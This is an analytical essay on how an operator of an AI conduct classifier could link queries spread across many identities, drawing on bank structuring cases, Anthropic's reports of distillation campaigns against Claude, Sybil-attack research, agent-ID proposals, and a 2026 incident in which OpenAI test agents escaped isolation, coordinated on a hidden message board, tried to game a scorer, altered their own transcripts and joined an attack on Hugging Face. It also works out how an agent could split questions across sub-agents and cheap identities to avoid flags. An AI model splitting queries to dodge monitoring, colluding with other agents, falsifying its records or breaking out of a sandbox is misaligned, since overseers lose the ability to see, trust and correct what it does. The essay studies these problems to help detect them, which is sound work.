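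The flag can still be useful at a figure of 17%, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 5 that the owner had committed another offence. The evidence behind these seizures had raised those odds about twentyfold if one cash business in 100 hides such an offence, but had less than doubled them if one in ten does. TIGTA's audit can't show which rate is closer to the truth because it didn't include accounts that had escaped suspicion.

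The files also contain signs that some owners were not trying to avoid reports. In 87 of the 235 sets of documents that TIGTA could examine (37%), the owner had made several transactions in one day and the bank had added them up and reported them. The owners were generally unaware that the bank did this. Adding up each day's transactions is a good way to catch people who don't know that banks do it, and they may well be the less practised splitters. In 68 sets (29%), some transactions exceeded $10,000, which would be odd for someone determined to avoid every report.

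Judges seldom heard these doubts before the seizure. Only six of the 235 sets contained evidence of an earlier interview with the owner. After the seizure, only one of the 252 owners with lawful money pursued the forfeiture case to a judge's decision, and she won because the government had missed a deadline. So almost no court tested whether the pattern was good enough evidence.

The IRS objected to TIGTA's distinction between lawful and unlawful money because the statute doesn't make it. TIGTA replied that the stated purpose of the seizure programme was to disrupt criminal enterprises. Most of these flags were probably right if avoiding the record is itself the wrongdoing, but most were false alarms if avoidance matters only as a sign of some other wrongdoing.

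By then the IRS had changed its practice. In October 2014 it announced that it would no longer seize lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with such civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 the year after. Structuring is still an offence, but under the Taxpayer First Act (2019) the IRS may seize money for it only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner split it to conceal a different crime. The owner can also ask for a prompt court hearing.

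### Counting questions instead of cash

Suppose the operator of a conduct classifier flags any identity that receives more than two "forbidden" answers in a day. Agent 7 received three in four minutes. If it knew the rule, it could have a sub-agent ask the third question to avoid being flagged. The bank rule suggests counting answers both by the agent that asks and by the principal it asks for. All three answers would then count against retailer R.

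But a large principal's total includes a lot of honest activity. If R runs 1,000 agents and each honestly receives one "forbidden" answer every 20 days, R's total will average 50 a day and will often be about seven higher or lower by chance. Three extra questions from agent 7 would not be noticeable in that total, but they would stand out if the operator counted only the questions about supplier T.

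Bank reports that combine many people's transactions pose a similar problem. Officials from several agencies told GAO that these reports are hard to interpret and may mix unrelated business. One bank had seen reports with more than 750 parties. Investigators opened 52% of the reports naming more than 50 parties in fiscal year 2023, compared with 2.3% of all reports, but GAO suspects this is because reports with more names match more searches.

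Common ownership also doesn't reliably show which transactions belong together. Banks asked for more guidance on separately incorporated businesses with the same owner, according to FinCEN (2012). An earlier ruling had dealt with someone who owned three such businesses and regularly used one's account to pay the others' expenses. Those businesses were connected by how the owner used the money as well as by common ownership. Similarly, a shared principal might be a reason to check whether agents acted together, but it wouldn't prove that they did.

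To add up split deposits, a bank also has to know who is at the counter. Some banks that GAO interviewed record this for every cash transaction, some start at amounts as low as $500, and three large ones do so only above $10,000. Recording it every time catches more splitting but collects personal details from many people who will never come near the limit. In a 2021 government survey, privacy was the third most common reason people gave for not having a bank account. To link questions, a classifier's operator would likewise have to identify even agents that ask one harmless question, and some honest principals might stop asking.

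A change of behaviour right after someone learns the rule is probably better evidence of purpose than a string of small deposits. In 93 of the 235 sets of documents, TIGTA found interviews with bank employees about what customers knew. A teller might remember that a customer took back some of the cash when the amount went over $10,000. The equivalent in a query log would be an agent that is warned about repeated questions and then continues the same line of questions under a new identity. Such a change can still be innocent. Many bank representatives told GAO that customers who are uncomfortable giving personal details will cancel a large transaction or break it up. Similarly, an agent may hand over to a sub-agent after a warning because its software always divides work that way.

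An operator could ask the principal for an explanation before imposing any penalty. IRS investigators said they often seized the money first because an owner who knew of the investigation might move it. An agent can't move the log entries it has made, so an operator has less reason to hurry, unless the agent is about to carry out the forbidden action while the operator waits for a reply.

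## Thousands of accounts used to copy Claude

A company that sells access to an AI model can add up a customer's queries only if it knows which accounts belong to that customer, and often it doesn't. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, says several Chinese competitors took advantage of this by using thousands of accounts in false names to collect Claude's answers, then training their own models on them. This is probably the best-documented case of AI queries spread over many identities, although nearly all the documentation is Anthropic's own.

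### About 670 exchanges per account

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gave the first detailed figures. The company counted over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) through about 24,000 accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the three companies went through resellers, which open accounts in bulk and sell access to them. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

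The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Anthropic doesn't give the period, but over a month this would be 22 a day, which a programmer might send in a morning. But the number varied widely. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, which must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic accuses the same three companies again, along with Alibaba, Xiaomi, SenseTime and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). The report gives dates or periods for some campaigns, so their daily rates can be calculated. Another figure for Alibaba comes from a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators in June, reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

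| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, passing on its customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Zhipu, collecting Claude's reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 280 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | 860 |

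A limit of 500 requests a day would have flagged the average account only during Alibaba's peak. Catching Moonshot's accounts would have required a limit so low that it also caught many honest users.

Pooling accounts can reveal an excess of requests that is too small to stand out in any one of them. Suppose an honest account sends an average of six data-analysis requests a day, with random variation (a Poisson distribution), and an account used for copying sends nine. About 15% of honest accounts will send nine or more on any given day, so nine requests from one account are hardly suspicious. But suppose the operator already has a reason to treat 1,000 accounts as a group. If they were honest, they would together send about 6,000 requests, usually within 80 or so of that number, so a total of 9,000 can't be chance.

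This works because the excess grows in proportion to the number of accounts, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. Real users vary more than the example assumes, and variation with a common cause, such as the end of a financial quarter, doesn't average out. A small excess is still much easier to see in a group than in one account.

Requests with ordinary wording can also look suspicious in bulk. Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Thousands of companies might send something like it, but Anthropic saw variations of such prompts arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. If 300 accounts sent 30,000 of them, each account would have sent an average of only 100.

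### What tied the accounts together

An operator has to know which accounts' logs to pool. In the DeepSeek case, Anthropic cites identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. These signs are evidence that the accounts are under common control, but not of who the controller is or what the controller wants. A company that openly runs 100 accounts from one office would produce the same signs.

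Anthropic named the companies based on IP addresses, technical infrastructure and metadata, information that accompanies a request but isn't part of the question. It says it traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own platforms.

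The attributions are more believable because such different kinds of evidence agree. Two accounts might use similar prompts because their owners copied them from the same website, much like the false links between Android apps built from one template. But copied prompts wouldn't as easily explain why the accounts also share a payment method and send synchronized requests.

But when clients use resellers, an operator can easily link accounts correctly and still blame the wrong client. Anthropic says that after it banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved to a second, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A shared payment method may identify only the reseller, and an operator that assigned the whole pool to Alibaba would add other companies' questions to Alibaba's record. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious activity to an organisation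 instead of only banning individual accounts. To do this, it needs evidence about individual requests as well as accounts.

The person who wrote a question may not know that it reached Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. One of these customers, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, wanted an analysis of surveillance footage of one person. The account was in a false name, but the request revealed a good deal about its author. If an intermediary passed agents' questions to a conduct classifier in the same way, the classifier's log would contain questions from agents that had never chosen to consult it, and the wording of those questions might be better evidence of their origin than the recorded identity.

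### The trace of making a copy

Distillation needs many answers because the new model learns from examples. Copiers also concentrate on the abilities they want most, which in these campaigns were mainly coding, reasoning and tool use. Anthropic therefore looks for large volume, repetitive requests and a narrow focus. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

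Anthropic says its own experiments produced substantial gains from fewer exchanges than the companies in the table collected. If so, smaller campaigns could also succeed, and they would be harder to find.

Questions put to the finished copy don't appear in Anthropic's log, because they go to whoever runs the copy. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which Anthropic says draws on abilities extracted from leading American models, is an open-weight model, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. After a single logged campaign, people can ask the copy millions of questions that Anthropic never sees.

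For a conduct classifier, evidence of copying would mainly be a reason to give clean records less weight. An operator who discovered a copying campaign in May could trust clean records less from then on, because some ill-intentioned agents might be asking the copy instead, and the log couldn't show how many.

A company can also obtain training data without sending the questions itself. According to Anthropic, some resellers save their customers' exchanges with Claude and sell them, and SenseTime bought such transcripts for its own training. Because the exchanges are varied questions from many real users, neither their volume nor their focus in the provider's log reveals the later use. SenseTime also used Claude to write the software that processed the transcripts, which may be how Anthropic found out.

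MiniMax's case is less certain. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company with no visible ties to it. The service offers only Anthropic and OpenAI models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that the reseller's purpose is to collect users' exchanges for training. That is plausible, but a reseller might also leave out Chinese models because its customers can easily get them elsewhere.

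### How far to trust Anthropic's account

Anthropic is both the injured company and a competitor of the firms it accuses. In a February post, it argued that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting sales of advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported. In June it asked Congress to close loopholes in those restrictions and to penalise the Chinese companies responsible, according to Music Business Worldwide. The February post gives totals and the kinds of evidence, but not the underlying records, so outsiders can't check whether the 24,000 accounts belong together.

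Anthropic's figures for Alibaba depend heavily on how and when it counts. In its June letter, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days, or 640,000 a day. In its September report, it counted over 151 million from May to July. Both figures can be right if Alibaba sent about 2.2 million a day after 5 June, more than three times as many as before. That is possible, since Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day. But Anthropic may have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after it wrote the letter, in which case the June figure was too low.

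The totals also include different kinds of use. Alibaba used Claude to develop its internal software as well as to produce training data, and Moonshot's total may include requests it only passed on for customers. The number of exchanges that went into training would matter more for judging copying, but Anthropic can't see most of that directly.

Other companies have reported similar activity. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers, according to Just Security. Google reported that it had disrupted campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models, according to The Hacker News. Both companies have the same commercial interest as Anthropic, but they have their own logs, so their reports are better evidence than another post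 from Anthropic would be, though they don't confirm Anthropic's numbers.

A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the American claims unfounded and politically motivated, according to ПРАЙМ's *Anthropic уличила китайских конкурентов в скрытом использовании Claude* (2026). News coverage seems to contain little from the accused companies. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment in October. Yet the Chinese government has reportedly opened investigations into DeepSeek and Moonshot over the claim that they sent customers' sensitive data to Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches*. The investigations suggest that the authorities didn't simply dismiss the claim, though they don't show that it is true.

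Other doubts concern the word "illicit". Fortune (2026) asked where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use on their own models. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, which Anthropic defends as fair use. These objections may affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but they don't affect whether the accounts had a common source.

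The most serious limit is that Anthropic can count only the campaigns it detected. A careful company that used few accounts, or bought all its data from resellers, may be missing from the count. The rise from three named companies in February to seven in September could reflect more copying, better detection or both. The accounts in the table may also differ from those that escaped detection.

### What changed by October 2026

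Each provider sees only the traffic to its own models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu sent tasks to another American company's leading model and used Claude mainly to grade the answers. Neither company's log contained the whole operation. Music Business Worldwide, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to share information about attempts to copy their models. Anthropic says antitrust rules still make such sharing hard for American AI companies, and it has asked Congress for help.

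In February, Anthropic tightened identity verification for students, security researchers and start-ups, whose accounts resellers had exploited most often. By September it could require any user to prove their identity if it saw signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it banned those who failed. Most honest users avoid this check, but an account that sends six ordinary requests a day may avoid it too, because the check applies only after something has raised suspicion.

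In an April memo, the White House warned foreign organisations about large-scale efforts to copy American AI systems, and Anthropic says Alibaba continued anyway, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. On 8 September, American agencies publicly accused Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation. The agencies' accusation carries more weight than a competitor's if they examined the evidence independently, but it is unclear how far they relied on the companies' own reports.

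In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed that new safeguards had cut the data collected by copiers by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, the claim rests on internal evaluations, and Anthropic admits that it doesn't know how long the safeguards will hold. If Anthropic measured the fall in traffic that it recognises as copying, the figure could mean that copiers have given up or have become better at hiding.

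Anthropic puts the safeguards' false-positive rate below 0.1%, but the effect on honest users depends on what the company counts. If the rate were exactly 0.1% per request and the errors were independent, an honest user who sent 670 requests would have a 49% chance of at least one wrongful block, so one block is poor evidence against a heavy user. Since 24 September, a wrongly blocked user may also have to pay for the request, because Anthropic charges for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts more expensive. Anthropic also says it has turned away trillions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) of paid traffic, which is some sign that it believes its own attributions.

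### Three questions instead of three million

Probing a conduct classifier may take far fewer queries than copying a model. If agent 7 had spread its three questions about supplier T over three accounts, pooling their logs would have helped little, because three questions is not an unusual total for any group of accounts.

Anthropic's September report describes one closer parallel. A company sent more than 12,000 requests to test which would get past the protection of Claude's reasoning, then used what it learned in a larger campaign. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority, so the search left thousands of refusals behind. It was much smaller than Alibaba's peak of 3 million exchanges, but 4,000 times as large as agent 7's search. A classifier that returns a clear "permitted" or "forbidden" would probably make such a search much shorter.

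Copying even a whole conduct classifier might be hard to notice. The classifier has a narrow task, so ordinary queries would be as narrowly focused as queries meant to copy it. If retailer R's 1,000 agents each asked 20 honest questions a day, they would produce 400,000 exchanges in 20 days, about as many as Anthropic attributes to Xiaomi over the same length of time. R could save the answers and train a model on them. Nobody knows how many answers a useful copy would need, but R might collect enough without asking any unusual questions.

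A large number of identities would also be weaker evidence of abuse for a public conduct classifier. Anthropic's rules forbid accounts in false names and access from China, so a network of such accounts is already evidence of a breach, whatever its users ask. But honest principals could consult a public classifier through hundreds of agents, each with its own name. And if consultation is free, as in Hadfield and Weingast's model, the classifier's operator has no payment records to compare. It would have to rely more on the content of the questions and on what it requires agents to disclose about who runs them.

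## Identifying AI agents and the sub-agents they start

An operator could avoid much of the work of linking accounts by requiring every agent to identify itself before it sends a query. Several proposals would do this for AI agents. Some would make each new identity harder to obtain, and others would make it easy to see that two identities belong to the same principal. Both ideas, and the main objections to them, are older than AI agents.

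### Why one party can pass for many

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), studied networks of computers that work together without a central manager. Their designers guard against a faulty or hostile computer by giving the same job to several computers. This fails if one computer can join under many names, because every copy of the job may then go to that computer. Douceur called this use of many names a Sybil attack and proved that, without a central authority to certify identities, it is always possible except under assumptions he considered unrealistic.

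Without such an authority, participants can judge a newcomer only by what it can do. Suppose they give each new identity a puzzle that keeps an ordinary computer fully busy for a minute. Two correct answers in that minute suggest two computers. But someone with 50 times the computing power can answer for 50 identities, so the test works only if everyone has about the same amount. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time, or one ordinary computer can solve the puzzles one after another and collect a new identity each minute. Asking accepted members to vouch for newcomers doesn't help much, because false identities can vouch for each other.

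A conduct classifier has a central authority, its operator, so Douceur's result doesn't rule out reliable identities, but it does mean that somebody has to certify them. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that each party gets only one identity. In practice, that takes a manual or in-person check, which may be expensive or slow in a large system. The authority also has to discover and cancel lost or stolen identities.

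### The price of a new name

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled a large group of players who keep meeting new partners and can change their names whenever they like. A bad reputation is no punishment if a player can change names and be as welcome as before. The players can still sustain cooperation if they treat every newcomer badly, including honest ones, until the newcomer has earned some standing. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement in their model does much better, given that players occasionally make mistakes.

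The operator of a conduct classifier would be in a similar position. If anyone can get a new identity for free, a clean record on an identity created yesterday is almost no evidence of good conduct, even if the agent using it is honest. An entry fee would let the operator trust newcomers sooner, but Friedman and Resnick note that it shuts out people who have little to gain from joining.

A simple relation shows what a fee does to someone who spreads queries over many identities. Suppose an identity costs c and the operator flags it after k suspicious queries. An agent that abandons each identity once it has a flag gets k answers from it, so n queries cost about c·n/k. (An agent that wants to avoid flags altogether must stop one query earlier and pays about c·n/(k − 1).)

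With c at $50 and k at 3, agent 7's three questions about supplier T would cost $50. The company that sent 12,000 requests to test the protection of Claude's reasoning would have needed 4,000 identities, at a cost of $200,000. A fee therefore seriously hinders a broad search but does little to stop an agent with a single plan.

The operator can make evasion more expensive by raising c or lowering k. Raising c hurts honest principals in proportion to the number of identities they need. Retailer R would pay $50,000 for its 1,000 agents before any of them had asked a question, and a corner shop might pay $50 to ask two questions a year. Lowering k looks cheaper, but it soon produces a great many false flags. Suppose an honest agent asks a suspicious-looking question once every two months on average, at random, and the operator starts a new count each month:

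| Suspicious queries before a flag (k) | Cost of 12,000 queries at $50 per identity | Honest agents flagged in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $120,000 | 0.02% |
| 3 | $200,000 | 1.4% |
| 2 | $300,000 | 9% |
| 1 | $600,000 | 39% |

Lowering k from 5 to 2 makes evasion 2.5 times as expensive but flags about 500 times as many honest agents. The rate of one question every two months is invented, but the imbalance appears whenever honest agents rarely ask such questions. An operator who needs to make evasion more expensive should probably raise c first.

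The relation c·n/k may overstate the evader's cost. If the count restarts each month, a patient agent can reuse the same identities. Also, c is the price of the cheapest identity an evader can get, which may be stolen or come from a reseller, like many of the 24,000 accounts in the Claude case. But c·n/k is too low if the operator can link identities, because the evader may then lose all of them when one is discovered.

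### What each design would add to the log

The designs would attach different information to agent 7's question about supplier T. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the basic unit is the agent instance, a running copy of an agent with its own user, history, tools and memory. The same model may run as thousands of instances for different users. An agent ID would identify one instance and carry certificates about it, for example about which tools it can use. In a separate step called identity binding, someone would verify a person's or company's identity and link it to the agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep that identity private and release it only to authorised parties, for instance for a lawsuit.

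Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, wants the law to require AI agents to be registered. Her model is the company register, where anyone with a claim against a business can find out whom to serve with legal papers. Each agent would have a public, durable and traceable identity. If the law makes users or developers liable for what their agents do, the register would show who is liable. Anyone who does business with an agent would have to check that its registration is valid, so revoking the registration would work as an off-switch.

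That duty falls on those who trade with agents, so it doesn't cover a public classifier that only gives advice. A malicious agent could register in order to buy and sell and still query the classifier anonymously. The classifier's operator would have to require registration itself, unless the agent's trading partners also began to ask for a receipt showing that the agent had consulted the classifier.

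Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more private version, which participants designed at a workshop in August. An agent would register with a third party and receive a pseudonym, which they compare to a licence plate. The pseudonym would mean little on its own, but the registry could trace it to the agent's principal. The registry would also hold a profile of the agent, listing the models it runs on, what its principal has authorised and perhaps the agent's goals. The other party to a transaction could ignore the pseudonym, check only that it exists, or ask for parts of the profile.

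If agent 7 and agent 8 have different pseudonyms, the operator of a query log can't see that both work for R. The proposal allows a neutral third party to hold the sensitive data and disclose it through due process of law if an agent's actions have caused harm. But a run of suspicious questions has harmed nobody yet, and the log would be much less useful as a warning if the operator could identify the principal only after the damage. A registry could perhaps confirm that two pseudonyms have the same principal without naming it.

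Pattison and colleagues want agents to declare their principals, and they treat a duty to state a purpose as part of staying within what the user has authorised. But where a person could use a service anonymously, they would by default require the agent to show only that somebody has authorised it. This exception could well cover a public classifier, since anyone may read a statute without giving a name. The log would then show that agent 7 had a principal, but not which one.

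A credential that gives each person one pseudonym would give the operator more of what it needs while revealing less personal information. Friedman and Resnick proposed free pseudonyms that their owners can't replace, and Adler and colleagues (2024) revived the idea as "personhood credentials". An issuer checks that someone is a real person who doesn't yet have a credential. The holder can then use the same pseudonym on every visit to a service without revealing a name, so the operator can count that person's queries. The pseudonym differs between services, so they can't combine their records.

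| Design | What the log would show beside the question | Could the operator see that agents 7 and 8 share a principal? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ID (Chan and colleagues) | The instance and its certificates | Only if the ID, or whoever holds the identity, reveals R |
| Public registration (Hadfield) | A registration that leads to an accountable party | Yes, if both agents are registered to R |
| Registry pseudonym (Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu) | A licence plate | Only if the registry answers |
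| Disclosure (Pattison and colleagues) | R's name, or only that someone authorised the agent | Only if R is named |
| One pseudonym per person | The same pseudonym on every visit | Yes for a person, but a company has many people |

None of these designs seems to be in general use for AI agents in late 2026. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu wrote in August that work on many protocols and standards is under way but at an early stage. Hadfield found no registration regime specific to AI in the United States, and the Chinese regimes she mentions cover algorithms and chatbots. Some of the parts already exist, such as banks' customer checks and the login standards that many websites use. Pattison and colleagues think developers could extend those standards to connect an agent to its user. But as Chan and colleagues observe, an agent ID is useful only if others recognise it, so a good design may still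 fail if too few people adopt it.

The similarity of the proposals is not strong evidence that they would work. Gillian Hadfield wrote or co-wrote three of the four papers on agents, and the fourth shares an author with one of hers. None of the four reports a trial of an ID scheme.

### Privacy and exclusion

An ID that helps an operator link an agent's questions also creates a record of what the agent's principal was thinking about. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu acknowledge that IDs may expose sensitive information, especially if central registries store it, and that people may have to prove they are not AI agents. They want limits on what registries collect and clear rules on who may use it. They also want stricter requirements for more consequential actions, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash.

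Asking whether something is allowed is among the least consequential things an agent can do, so by that standard a classifier should probably require very little identification. As a compromise, the operator might let anyone ask a first question anonymously but require an ID from an agent that wants to ask again after a "forbidden" answer. But an agent without an ID can come back as a new visitor, which is the problem of free names again.

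One pseudonym per person would close that gap without requiring a name, but an honest person whom the operator wrongly flagged couldn't start over under a new one, so flags would have to expire or be open to appeal. The credential also depends on an issuer who checks people, and someone without the right documents may not get one. People could also lend or sell their credentials, and a company like R could ask through as many pseudonyms as it has willing employees.

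Tying identities to a principal has a similar weakness, since anyone who can create principals can create identities. Founding a company costs money, so c is higher than for an email address, but companies are not scarce. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu report proposals in Argentina and Delaware for companies that agents would run, and they warn that people might use agents' legal personhood to shift liability onto the agents. If the operator traces a query to such a company, it may learn little about who wanted the answer.

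Strict identification can also drive away the agents it was meant to identify. Suppose IDs double d, the chance of flagging an ill-intentioned agent that asks openly, from 0.3 to 0.6, but also raise e, the share of ill-intentioned agents that go around the log, from 0 to 0.5. The overall chance of flagging an ill-intentioned agent, (1 − e)d, is still 0.3. If all the honest agents stay, a flag has the same weight as before, but coverage has fallen from 100% to 50% and every honest agent has had to register. The operator would gain only if fewer than half of the ill-intentioned agents left.

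### The Hugging Face incident

All these schemes assume that the agent or its principal is the right thing to identify, but an incident in July 2026 showed that a single agent can be a very poor choice. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Many found a way to leave each other messages through an internal service that distributes software packages. Some then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

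METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to examine the records at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. These agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, about 58 each on average, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

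Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents tried to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. An ill-intentioned agent would have much the same reason to find out how a conduct classifier works.

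The agents divided this work among themselves. METR estimates that one of them sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that came from it, directly or through other agents. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task so that the rest could learn from the result. Others looked for agents that had little of their budget left and recruited them to run such experiments.

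If agents consulted a conduct classifier in this way, a different agent would often act on the answer. The operator might flag the agent that asked, whose task was nearly over, while another agent with a clean record used the answer. The cost relation fails here too, because it counts a flagged identity as a loss of c, but an identity that its owner is about to discard has almost no value left.

A record of which agent started which would not have solved the problem. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu want ID systems to track how agents are copied, split and merged. This would connect agent 7 to a sub-agent it started, but the agents on the board were not each other's sub-agents. OpenAI had started them on separate tasks, and they found each other later. Recording their common principal would have connected them, but it would also have connected them to thousands of other OpenAI agents that never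 used the board.

The group that shared information was a much better unit. METR says only that there were "tens of thousands" of agents. If there were 20,000, and all the attackers used the board, an agent picked at random had a 3.5% chance of taking part in the attack, and an agent from the board had a 58% chance. In the terms used for flags, use of the board had a weight of about 39. This figure is rough because METR obtained most of its transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, and could have missed attackers that had not. Of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it.

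An outside operator would see only the questions, not such a board. It could look for groups of agents that ask about the same unusual matter or continue a line of questions where another agent stopped. These patterns are weaker evidence than messages in which agents assign each other tasks.

### When people read the records

OpenAI had some of the evidence long before it understood what had happened. Its own technical report gives these dates:

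| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message on an early version of the board |
| About 26 May | An internal team notices an agent using the board and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of the software service |
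| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert starts a new investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably involved |

The attribution came nine days after the break-in began and 69 days after the first message, but responders needed only about a day once they took up the alert of 19 July. Most of the delay came from not recognising that the records mattered. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the board's significance in early July, even though responders had found it on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed and failed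 to act on.

Names played little part in attributing the breach. Until early July, many of the agents shared one credential for the software service, so it couldn't be used to tell which agent had done what. This was almost the reverse of a Sybil attack, in which one party uses many names. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach by comparing records with Hugging Face. It had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the breach. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found that account and the name of an OpenAI server.

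Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu cite the incident as a reason for agent IDs, since future agents may be harder to trace. But an ID identifies only an agent that shows it, and these agents used credentials belonging to real Hugging Face users. IDs would have helped Hugging Face only if it had recognised that its visitor was an agent and required an ID as well as a valid user credential. The survey's warning about stolen identities also applies to agent IDs.

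Working out which agent had done what took far more effort than tracing the attack to OpenAI. METR's team had a copy of the board, taken on 20 July, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They traced messages back to the agents that wrote and read them, and a sample of 100 messages showed that agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The work took six days on OpenAI's premises, and the model use cost about $400,000, or some $300 per transcript. Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the team relied heavily on AI agents, which made errors. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that they had misled the team.

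METR found that agents had altered the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it points out that better forgeries would have been harder to notice. But OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication.

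The agents tried to falsify their transcripts because they believed the scorer would read them and fail any agent that had reached the result in the wrong way. According to METR, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The same motive could apply to any log that its users know about. A query log is harder to tamper with because the operator writes it on its own machines, but an agent can still describe its plan falsely.

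OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own judgement in hindsight, and METR did not examine it. An alert alone would not have been enough, since staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue. The more useful change may be OpenAI's new rule that staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

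A classifier's operator would have less evidence than OpenAI did. It could pause its answers to a suspicious group of agents, but the principal would hold the transcripts showing which agents had passed an answer on. METR saw OpenAI's transcripts because OpenAI invited it to, and a principal that had sent its agents to probe the classifier would have little reason to let outsiders see its own.

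## Tax advisers who ask on a client's behalf

An agent with a reliable ID can still keep its principal's name out of the log if somebody else sends the question. Taxpayers have a similar choice. They can ask the tax authority in advance how it will treat a plan, which puts the question in the authority's files, or they can ask a private adviser, who may have a duty to keep the question secret.

### What the taxpayer gives up for an answer

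An advance tax ruling is a tax authority's written statement of how the law applies to one taxpayer's plan. The US version is called a letter ruling, and the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025) sets out the procedure for 2026. A request must give the names and tax numbers of the parties, the business reasons for the transaction, and copies of the contracts. An adviser may prepare the request, but the taxpayer personally signs a declaration under penalty of perjury that the facts are true and complete. Advisers ordinarily can't ask in their own name how a transaction would affect a client, because the ruling has to concern the requester's own tax.

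In return, the taxpayer can usually rely on the ruling, though nobody else can. The IRS will withdraw the ruling retroactively if the taxpayer misstated or left out a fact it depended on.

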